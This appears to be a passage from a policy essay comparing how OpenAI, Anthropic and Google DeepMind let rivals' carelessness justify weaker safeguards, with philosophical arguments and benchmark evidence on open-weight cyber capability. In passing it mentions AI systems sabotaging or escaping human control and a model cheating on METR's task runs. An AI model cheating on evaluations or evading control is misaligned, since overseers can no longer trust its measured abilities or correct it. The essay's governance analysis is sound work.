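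Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and reached version 3.4 in July. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. It says the previous policy aimed to reduce the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. That description fits the 2023 policy better than the version replaced in 2026, which already contained the exception for rivals that lack safeguards.

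Anthropic justifies this by citing a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all took precautions but one party may gain little by taking them alone. Total catastrophic risk depends on several developers. If one pauses to build protections while others train and release models with weak ones, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The world could then be less safe than if that company had carried on. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

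Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons when it announced version 3. It had expected capability thresholds to create agreement about when a model was dangerous, but they turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

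The collective-action argument depends on the company that keeps developing being more careful than the rivals that would lead if it stopped. Several companies could each believe this of themselves. The argument also depends on how rivals react, because a company that keeps developing may push them to go faster.

A rival's carelessness is also a weaker reason to loosen filters than to continue development. A company that keeps strict filters on a released model may lose customers, but it can still train its next model and do research on it.

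Anthropic's own plans partly reflect this difference. Once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include filters, access controls and security against theft of the weights. It plans to do so even if a rival lacks such protections. Its plans fall short of its recommendations for the industry only at higher levels of capability. For novel weapons of this kind, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more types of request, but it recommends that the industry make both filters and security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat them.

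Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has a fixed baseline. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Like OpenAI, Anthropic therefore considers rivals only when deciding how to respond to a model that reaches this threshold.

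Of the policy's four capability thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one AI systems that could carry out sabotage in important settings, and one automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks, so the policy has no threshold designed for the kind of decision Anthropic faced over access to Mythos.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy describes three situations in which competitors' actions add to Anthropic's obligations. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or are part of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

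- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment for as long as this takes, unless it comes to believe that it no longer has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay until it can.
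- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. This commitment is not limited to highly capable models.

The appendix contains no commitment to delay in the situation that motivated the rewrite, when a competitor has a highly capable model and weak protections. The second commitment requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so it no longer applies if even one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and Anthropic (2026) confirms in a note to version 3.1 that it remains free to do so. Later in 2026 it delayed the pretraining of new frontier models, the first long stage of their training, by six weeks. It said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents,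 according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has evidence that a rival is careless, so they stay in place if it cannot find out what the rival is doing. Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that it is clearly ahead or that its competitors are careful, so if it cannot find out, neither commitment requires it to delay. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to determine which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

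OpenAI's clause also covers a different decision from the first two commitments in Appendix A. It is about how strong the safeguards on a dangerous model must be, while they are about whether to hold back models that could transform AI research. Someone might want a high standard of proof before a company weakens a filter and still think that a company should not stop work whenever it knows little about its competitors. But if a highly capable model could do much more harm, uncertainty about rivals is also a reason to be more careful with it.

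### Absolute and marginal risk in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some internal ones. For each threat, the company assesses the absolute risk that remains after its protections, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. In the hospital example, such a report would have to include the 31 attacks as well as the increase of one.

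Further duties apply if Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis. It defines this as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower, given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. It must then report:

- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors;
- how much the comparison affected its assessment;
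- what benefits there are in keeping its models available or developing better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

A sceptic could question the word "unavoidably", because a developer that influences other developers, by setting an example or by accelerating competition, cannot treat all the risk they create as given.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If a marginal analysis plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it. Anthropic must arrange an external review when the public version of a report on a highly capable model omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one. Relying on a marginal analysis does not automatically require an external review.

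OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the marginal-risk argument in different ways. OpenAI's clause bars it from lowering its safeguards if doing so would meaningfully increase overall risk. This is a clearer stopping point than Anthropic's approach provides, as long as someone can measure whether OpenAI has reached it. Anthropic sets no such limit, but it has to explain more, and people outside its management have to agree. Its reports therefore give readers more to examine, including an admission of high absolute risk, which OpenAI's clause does not require.

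*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), broadly favours the new policy's candour, on the grounds that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow in practice. The assessment supports the Risk Reports and published safety goals because they add transparency, but notes that both still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. The main concern is that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything to compensate. The assessment leaves open whether the change will do good overall, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

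GovAI's preference for honesty is persuasive when a promise is impossible to keep, as the security standard in the RAND report may be for a single company. It is less persuasive when a promise is only expensive to keep, because employees, customers and governments can hold the company to it, and that may be why the company keeps it. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons, which it did alone and at a reasonable cost.

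### Google DeepMind's looser condition

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 rested on similar reasoning but set fewer conditions. It recommended certain protections for the industry as a whole, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's protocols might therefore depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This left the company much more discretion than OpenAI's clause did. Google DeepMind did not have to confirm anything about a particular rival, keep its safeguards stronger than that rival's, or announce that it was holding off on the protocols.

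The company published a third version on 22 September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that it covers more risks and refines how the company assesses them. They updated their announcement in April 2026.

The table compares what triggers each provision and what the developer must then do. The section *Whether the criterion lowers safety standards over time* covers whether any developer has used one.

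| Provision | Trigger | Conditions or effect | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May lower safeguards in that area if it confirms the facts, overall risk does not meaningfully rise and its safeguards stay above the rival's | Acknowledge the change; share evidence that its safeguards are stronger |
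| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protection | May lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge overall risk; make the case for regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: clear lead | It has a highly capable model and no competitor will soon | Delays until it has a strong argument that risk is contained, or loses its lead | Regular Risk Reports |
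| Anthropic, version 3.4: careful competitors | All competitors with highly capable models can show that risk is contained | Matches or exceeds their protection, and delays until it can | Regular Risk Reports |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: better protection elsewhere | A competitor has a significantly better measure at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it; need not delay | Regular Risk Reports |
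| Anthropic, version 3.4: marginal analysis | Industry-wide risk is high and the case for going ahead relies partly on rivals' risk | Board and Trust must approve if the analysis plays a major role | Comparison with competitors, its role in the decision, benefits and advocacy |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | May decide not to adopt its own | None specific to this decision |

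## The case against counting rivals' models in the baseline

Opponents of the parity argument would judge a developer's safeguards by how dangerous its own model is, whatever its rivals have released. Some want a limit on absolute risk. Others would keep measuring marginal risk but fix the baseline at a time before modern AI. Anthropic took roughly this position in 2023, when it left other companies' models out of its comparison. In 2025, Williams and colleagues found thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, at least six of which referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

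### Limits on absolute risk

Older industries often have absolute limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An operator cannot justify exceeding the limit by showing that a neighbouring plant is worse. The equivalent for an AI developer might be a limit on the yearly probability that its model contributes to an attack that kills thousands of people, and a rival's release would not raise that limit.

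The nuclear limit applies to each plant, so total risk still grows when a country builds more plants. Similarly, ten AI developers could each stay under their limit while their combined risk was too high. A regulator who cared about the total would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the developers, including any that enter the market later.

The more common objection is that nobody can estimate the absolute risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to enforce a limit. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Ziosi and colleagues criticise these thresholds for neglecting circumstances outside the model, such as who is trying to attack whom. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in risk. They distinguish such dangers from those that AI creates, such as a system that escapes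 human control. Without AI, the risk from these new dangers is zero, so absolute risk is the same as the increase over a pre-AI baseline.

Uncertainty can also be a reason for a stricter limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for errors in the estimates. It favors setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now over waiting for better data.

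Still, a difference in risk is sometimes easier to estimate than total risk, which is one reason to fix the baseline rather than abandon marginal risk.

### What a moving baseline hides

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* explains how total risk can become unacceptable even though each new model seems safe enough. Suppose hospitals suffered 10 attacks a year in 2023, and ten models are then released in turn, each adding 2 attacks a year. If each release may add at most 2 attacks a year to the risk from existing models, all ten pass and hospitals end up with 30 attacks a year, even if nobody cheats or miscalculates. If attacks may instead rise by at most 15 a year above the 2023 level, the eighth model fails because it would take the rise from 14 to 16.

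The second rule's fixed baseline keeps rivals' models from hiding the danger of a new one, but the rule works only if somebody also compares the total danger from all the models with the level in 2023. An uplift study usually measures one model. If researchers compared each of the ten models separately with a search engine, they might find the same small effect ten times and pass every model without adding up the effects.

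Alaga and Chen found that companies' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. They recommend that developers say which one they mean and be more open about the factors behind the risk, but they do not ask developers to give up post-AI baselines. They also want developers to prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

The first recommendation would take developers very little effort. A developer could publish its marginal risk against both baselines. Reducing aggregate risk is much harder for a single company, because it can withdraw only its own hosted models. Once several developers have published dangerous weights, none of them can lower the total risk by changing its access rules, so most of the preparation has to come before those releases.

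The Berkeley researchers advise developers against comparing a new model only with other available models, because risk could then grow exponentially. If each release is allowed to raise the risk by 10% of its current level, ten releases could multiply it by about 2.6. Their advice allows developers to compare a new model with rivals' models if they also compare it with a fixed baseline.

Ziosi and colleagues treat the matter as an open problem, asking how to conceive of risk so that it stays comparable across different measures and sensitive to accumulation across all AI systems. They warn that developers who benchmark themselves against one another may gain a false sense of safety. They classify the problem as a shortcoming in implementation, a category they reserve for matters on which experts broadly agree. That seems optimistic, because developers and their critics still disagree about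 whether rivals' models belong in the baseline.

A fixed baseline has its own problems, which get worse as it ages. By 2030 it will be hard to find a control group that works as people did in 2023, since participants will have learned from AI systems and the web will contain much of what those systems wrote. Defenders will also have changed, so a comparison with 2023 that includes today's attackers but not today's automated patching would overstate the risk.

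The more serious complaint is that a fixed baseline can require a developer to maintain safeguards that protect nobody. Suppose a small model released in 2028 gives the same help with cyberattacks as a model that anyone has been able to download since 2026. If the baseline is fixed at the tools of 2023, the new model looks dangerous and its developer must vet customers, even though any attacker can use the older model instead.

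Moving the baseline forward would solve this, but regulators would then stop counting the risk that had built up in the meantime. In the example with ten models, a regulator who replaced the 2023 baseline with the world after the tenth release would record an increase of zero attacks a year instead of 20. A better solution is to keep the old baseline for measuring the total increase and use a newer one to decide whether a particular safeguard still does any good. This gives up the strict view, since rivals' models would again affect what a developer has to do. But the developer could no longer call the situation safe merely because its own contribution was small.

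### Safety practice in other fields

David Krueger, an AI researcher, objects that people in other dangerous occupations are not allowed to excuse themselves by pointing to someone equally reckless. He imagines a laboratory that does gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Its security is so poor that it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each month. He argues that learning of another laboratory just as careless would obviously not make the first one's work more acceptable.

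He is right about the laboratory, but a supporter of the parity argument could agree with him, because the second laboratory adds to the risk from the first. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic within a year is about 11 per cent with one laboratory and 21 per cent with both. Someone who cared only about marginal risk would therefore also want to close the second laboratory.

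A closer parallel would be two companies that sell dangerous virus samples to anyone who orders them. If one company refused a terrorist, the terrorist could buy from the other, so one company's caution may save nobody. Most people would probably still condemn both, but they would need a reason other than the extra risk each one adds.

The original example fits AI accidents better. A developer whose model might escape its control or give users dangerous medical advice resembles the careless laboratory, because another developer's accidents don't replace its own. But the risks may not be fully independent. If two developers use the same unsafe technique, both models may fail for the same reason, and the second model may add less to the chance of catastrophe than the second laboratory does.

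Biosecurity is also less clear-cut than Krueger's example suggests. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people in the field sometimes consider the added risk of one more laboratory fairly low, whereas work with a new pathogen would bring new risks. But these laboratories are strictly regulated, so an outsider can check whether the added risk is low.

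Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting a company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Harms add up in aviation too, since a crash on one airline does nothing to prevent a crash on another. European transport regulation does include a relative standard, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. But that standard requires the operator of a new train to match good practice, while a developer who invokes parity compares its safeguards with those of a careless rival.

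Krueger's second objection is that marginal-risk reasoning, once it becomes normal, gets in the way of cooperation. He thinks developers ought to be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and he objects to the general policy more than to any single company's decision. Koessler and colleagues describe a version of the problem in which developers also count the systems they expect competitors to release. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it thought the others would. The companies could create the situation they had used as an excuse, even if no dangerous model existed at the start.

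Defenders of competitor clauses could answer that conditional promises are a normal way to cooperate. If a company will keep its safeguards only while its rivals keep theirs, the rivals have a reason not to relax, since they would gain little advantage if everybody followed. But if the company carries out this threat, it harms hospitals and other potential victims as well as the rival. The threat also works only if companies can see each other's safeguards, and often they cannot.

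The remaining defence is that a lone careful developer may lose customers, and with them its influence over the industry. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards can be costly and slow, but point out that caution also has commercial advantages. Customers and skilled staff may prefer a company they trust, and a company that is ahead of future rules may have more say in how governments write them. These advantages are probably strongest with banks and hospitals, and weakest with customers who want a model that refuses less. Losing influence is a real drawback, but a developer that cites it should show that it is losing customers because of the safeguard in question.

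### When somebody else would do it anyway

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) discusses whether it is wrong to take part in a harm that will happen anyway. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", he considers a scientist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks the country would do better without the programme but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover mentions that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. The arms sales are especially close to an AI developer's case, because a buyer whom one supplier turns away can go to another.

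If this excuse always worked, it would justify almost anything, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or torturer. But Glover thinks an act's consequences determine whether it is right, so he cannot reject the excuse merely because it sounds bad. Instead, he looks for consequences that people overlook when they use it.

Some harms are too small to notice individually. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers again lose their whole lunch, though no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total, which is one lunch, as in the first raid. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

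The principle applies to releases whose effects are too small for an evaluation to detect. If twenty such releases contribute equally to a noticeable rise in attacks, each developer has caused a twentieth of that rise. The principle does not apply where a rival already gives every attacker all the help they can use, because another developer's release then adds nothing.

Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, rejects the response of asking the scientist what would happen if everyone did the same. A fair description of the scientist's choice has to mention that an equally qualified person will take the job if he refuses. Once the question includes this, it has the same answer as asking about his choice alone. Ignoring what others will do can lead to disaster, as when a country in a nuclear stand-off disarms by itself and its enemy destroys it. Similarly, the world would be safer if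 every developer kept strict safeguards, but that doesn't show it will be safer if only one does.

Glover has more confidence in what he calls side effects. A scientist who takes the job makes weapons research a little more respectable among his colleagues. One who refuses on principle can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, and might also do useful work elsewhere. Side effects can produce a spiral, in which each person's act makes others more likely to do the same, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. It is hard to predict when a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, but Glover thinks anyone who cares about consequences must allow for the possibility.

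For an unknown scientist with a large family and no other job prospects, these effects may be too small to outweigh the reasons for accepting. Glover contrasts such people with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal others would notice. The largest AI developers are in Russell's position because their rivals study their safety policies, and some might use a decision by Anthropic or OpenAI to relax a filter as a reason to relax their own.

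Fairness may count against the developer as well. Glover finds the complaint of unfairness plausible against a man who stops helping to push a car, because the others must then push harder, but not against a person who doesn't vote, because that makes voting no harder for anyone else. A developer that drops an expensive safeguard and wins customers from more careful companies is like the man who stops pushing, since it makes caution more expensive for the others. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on Glover's essay, adds that people who care about fairness may object to unfair conduct even when it burdens nobody.

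But Glover accepts the excuse where the side effects are too weak. He rejects the alternative, refusing to take part in a wrong whatever the result, because other people may suffer for the sake of one person's moral purity. In the AI case, those people might be the owners of a small hospital, denied a tool for finding flaws even though attackers already have one just as good.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, though together they killed him. Parfit argues that an act that makes nobody worse off by itself can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

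When companies count each other's models in their baselines, their marginal risk figures can omit most of the harm they add together. In the earlier example with two companies, attacks rose from 14 a year to 30 with one model open and 31 with both. If each company counts the other's open model, each reports a marginal risk of one attack a year. Together they have added 17, so 15 appear in neither company's figures. This can happen even when one company went first, because both can restrict a hosted model at any time. A year after the releases, each could refuse to do so on the grounds that it would prevent only one attack a year.

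Parfit's argument has less force when one developer has already published its weights, because the two developers can no longer prevent the harm by acting together. "Someone else will do it anyway" is then a good excuse for the second developer, provided that attackers can get the same help from the published model and that the second developer's decision won't lead others to relax. The excuse is weak for accidents, because each developer's accidents add to the total. It is also weak when the other developer hasn't yet acted, or when two companies each use it about the other and both could still change course.

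Glover also argues, in a conclusion he says he has hidden at the end of his essay, that when the excuse is sound, it may sometimes be better not to say so in public, because people who heard it would use it where it doesn't apply. OpenAI, by contrast, has promised to say so publicly whenever it lowers its safeguards because of a rival. Such an announcement could encourage other companies to lower theirs too, but if OpenAI kept the decision secret, nobody outside the company could check whether the excuse was sound.

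## How well parity between models can be established

A parity claim is true only if a rival's model has comparable dangerous capabilities and equal or weaker safeguards. OpenAI has promised to confirm this rigorously before it lowers its own safeguards, which assumes that such confirmation is possible. It is much easier for outsiders when the rival has published its model's weights.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

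The fullest published case for parity concerns gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who downloads the model and trains it further. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking, neither of which OpenAI released.

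The team compared these versions with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its High level in both fields. If gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High too. If it did no better than the open models, its release would add little to what people could already download.

In biology, the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and trailed it on every other internal test. Even that one-point lead is doubtful, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports results for the release version instead of a nearly finished one, shows o3 ahead on that test too.

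How gpt-oss compared with the open models depended on the test. It was level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 at finding errors in published laboratory protocols, and indistinguishable from all three models on long written answers about biological threats. It was clearly ahead of all three on a test that asked models to work out what had gone wrong in 52 laboratory procedures, which scientists had written down from their own work and which were not available online. None of the models reached 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with doctorates. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

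Extra training helped much less with hacking. On professional-level contest problems the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each contest problem to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but making them on a live system would probably get the attacker detected.

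The rival open models did not get the same extra training, so the study probably underestimates what an attacker could do with them. This is the safer mistake for a parity claim, because it overstates how much the developer's own model advances on its rivals. Underestimating its own model would falsely reassure the developer. OpenAI's extra training reduced that risk but may not have gone far enough, since the team had fairly small training sets, basic tools and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

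A more awkward problem was that the set of competing models changed during the study. SecureBio treated DeepSeek R1 as the strongest open model and found the trained gpt-oss generally ahead of it. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that they were competitive with gpt-oss. OpenAI's conclusion that the release would not significantly advance open models therefore relied heavily on two models that SecureBio had not tested.

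OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and questioned the study team for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. One change was a new test of protocol errors that models could not have seen in training, probably the one on which gpt-oss came out clearly ahead. The review therefore seems to have made the evidence less favourable to OpenAI's case, which is a good sign. But reviewing methods is a weaker check than repeating the experiments, and OpenAI produced all the results except those from SecureBio's tests.

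The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the specially trained versions fell short of High in biology and in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues say that this finding and the comparison with other open models both contributed to the decision to release. Parity was only a second reason to release a model that OpenAI already considered below its threshold. For this release, OpenAI did not have to show that a model above the threshold was acceptable because an equally dangerous one existed, which is the case where a competitor clause matters. Because a few points could then separate a harmless release from a catastrophic one, the comparison would need to be much more precise.

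### How far open models trail closed ones

When gpt-oss was released, it already had open rivals of similar ability, but the most capable closed models usually have none. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how long open models take to catch up in cybersecurity.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, some manageable for a data analyst and others hard for people with ten years in the field, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag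 of almost seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber work even at release.

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for the open models of early and mid-2025, so the gap has narrowed. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model can also stall on a network because it loses track of a long plan, even though it has the skill to break into the next machine. AISI warns that these results do not show anything about other capabilities, so a developer could not cite them in a decision about biology. The results also do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

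Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July with its weights due later, had not repeated it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

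CAISI had already examined GLM-5.2 alone. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI gets these rankings from a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

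*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results together, which lets it compare models that did not all take the same tests. Under this method, two models with equal θ should have the same chance of success on every task, but real models have different strengths. A single ability score is therefore useful for estimating how far one model lags behind another, and much less useful for deciding whether both can do the same dangerous task.

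Others have measured the lag in general ability. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put it at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete in half of attempts. Its figure is close to the four months that the research group Epoch AI had estimated in May 2026, though Mozilla campaigns for open models and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. Epoch's figure for cybersecurity alone is higher. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, matched the scores of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Most recently, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind,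 the lowest estimate, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177.

| Source | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | Leading open models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
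| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

CAISI found a smaller gap in cybersecurity than in overall ability, and Epoch found the opposite. They tested different models on different tasks, so both may be right, but a developer could pick results from this table to support a claim of either a short lag or a long one.

All the estimates imply that a parity claim based on open models is weakest just after a closed model comes out, when no open model is likely to match it, and gets stronger over the next six months. These lags are for the best open models running on suitable hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Someone who wants to run a model privately therefore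 faces a larger gap than a hosting company's customer does.

### General scores and test set-ups

Models that look equal on general tests can differ greatly on dangerous tasks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two closed models, in per cent, show how much:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
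| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits for known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 was within the margin of error of Mythos on the science questions but scored less than half as much on ExploitBench. The mathematics test is so easy for all three models that it hardly separates them. The table also complicates the May 2026 claim that OpenAI's cyber model was roughly on par with Mythos. GPT-5.5, the standard model that OpenAI called just as smart as its cyber model, did slightly better than Mythos on hacking challenges but far worse at building exploits. Whether the companies' models were at parity therefore depended on which of these skills an attacker needed.

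A model can also earn a moderate average score while lacking a crucial skill. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress such as crashing a program. But in 41 tasks it never achieved the most serious outcome, an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best models achieved this in 20 tasks on average. Similarly, The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports tests by the company Vals in which an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of network-hacking tasks, while Daybreak, a model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, completed 81%. Judging parity from these figures would require knowing which tasks account for the 8-point difference.

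The same model can also get very different scores depending on the test set-up and how the results are counted. When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize used its standard test software to score the model at 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a general benchmark. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing context. METR's estimates of the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. A developer could make a rival look equal, or far behind, by choosing among such figures.

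Smaller choices matter too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The number of attempts can matter more, and Wallace and colleagues modelled its effect when they estimated the 367 attempts for gpt-oss. In their formula the share of problems that a model solves within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

where *p* is its chance of success on one attempt and α reflects the fact that repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. With α = 1, a model that succeeds 5% of the time on one attempt succeeds about 46% of the time within 12. A tester who allowed one model a single attempt and the other a dozen could therefore create a large gap between identical models.

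Some set-ups even reverse the ranking. In November 2026 the Israeli security company A Security tested seven models in its own system for attacking web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86%, and none of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did better. Each test application had 14 flaws, so the difference between 86% and 93% is one flaw. The system also gave every model the same 100 leads and divided the work among four agents. This probably helped models that are good at individual steps but poor at long plans, the weakness that AISI suspected in its network tests.

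The vendor's test does not show that AISI and CAISI were wrong. But real attackers may well build a system like A Security's, and its results would then be a better guide to what they can do with an open model. A comparison should therefore test both models with the best set-up that the attackers in question could plausibly assemble.

### What outsiders can learn about a rival's safeguards

The premise about safeguards is easiest to establish when the rival's weights are public. Users can strip protections from such a model, so the only safeguards that matter are those a capable attacker cannot remove, and there may be none. But a person who uses the same model through a hosting company faces that company's rules and filters, so the comparison can differ for less capable users.

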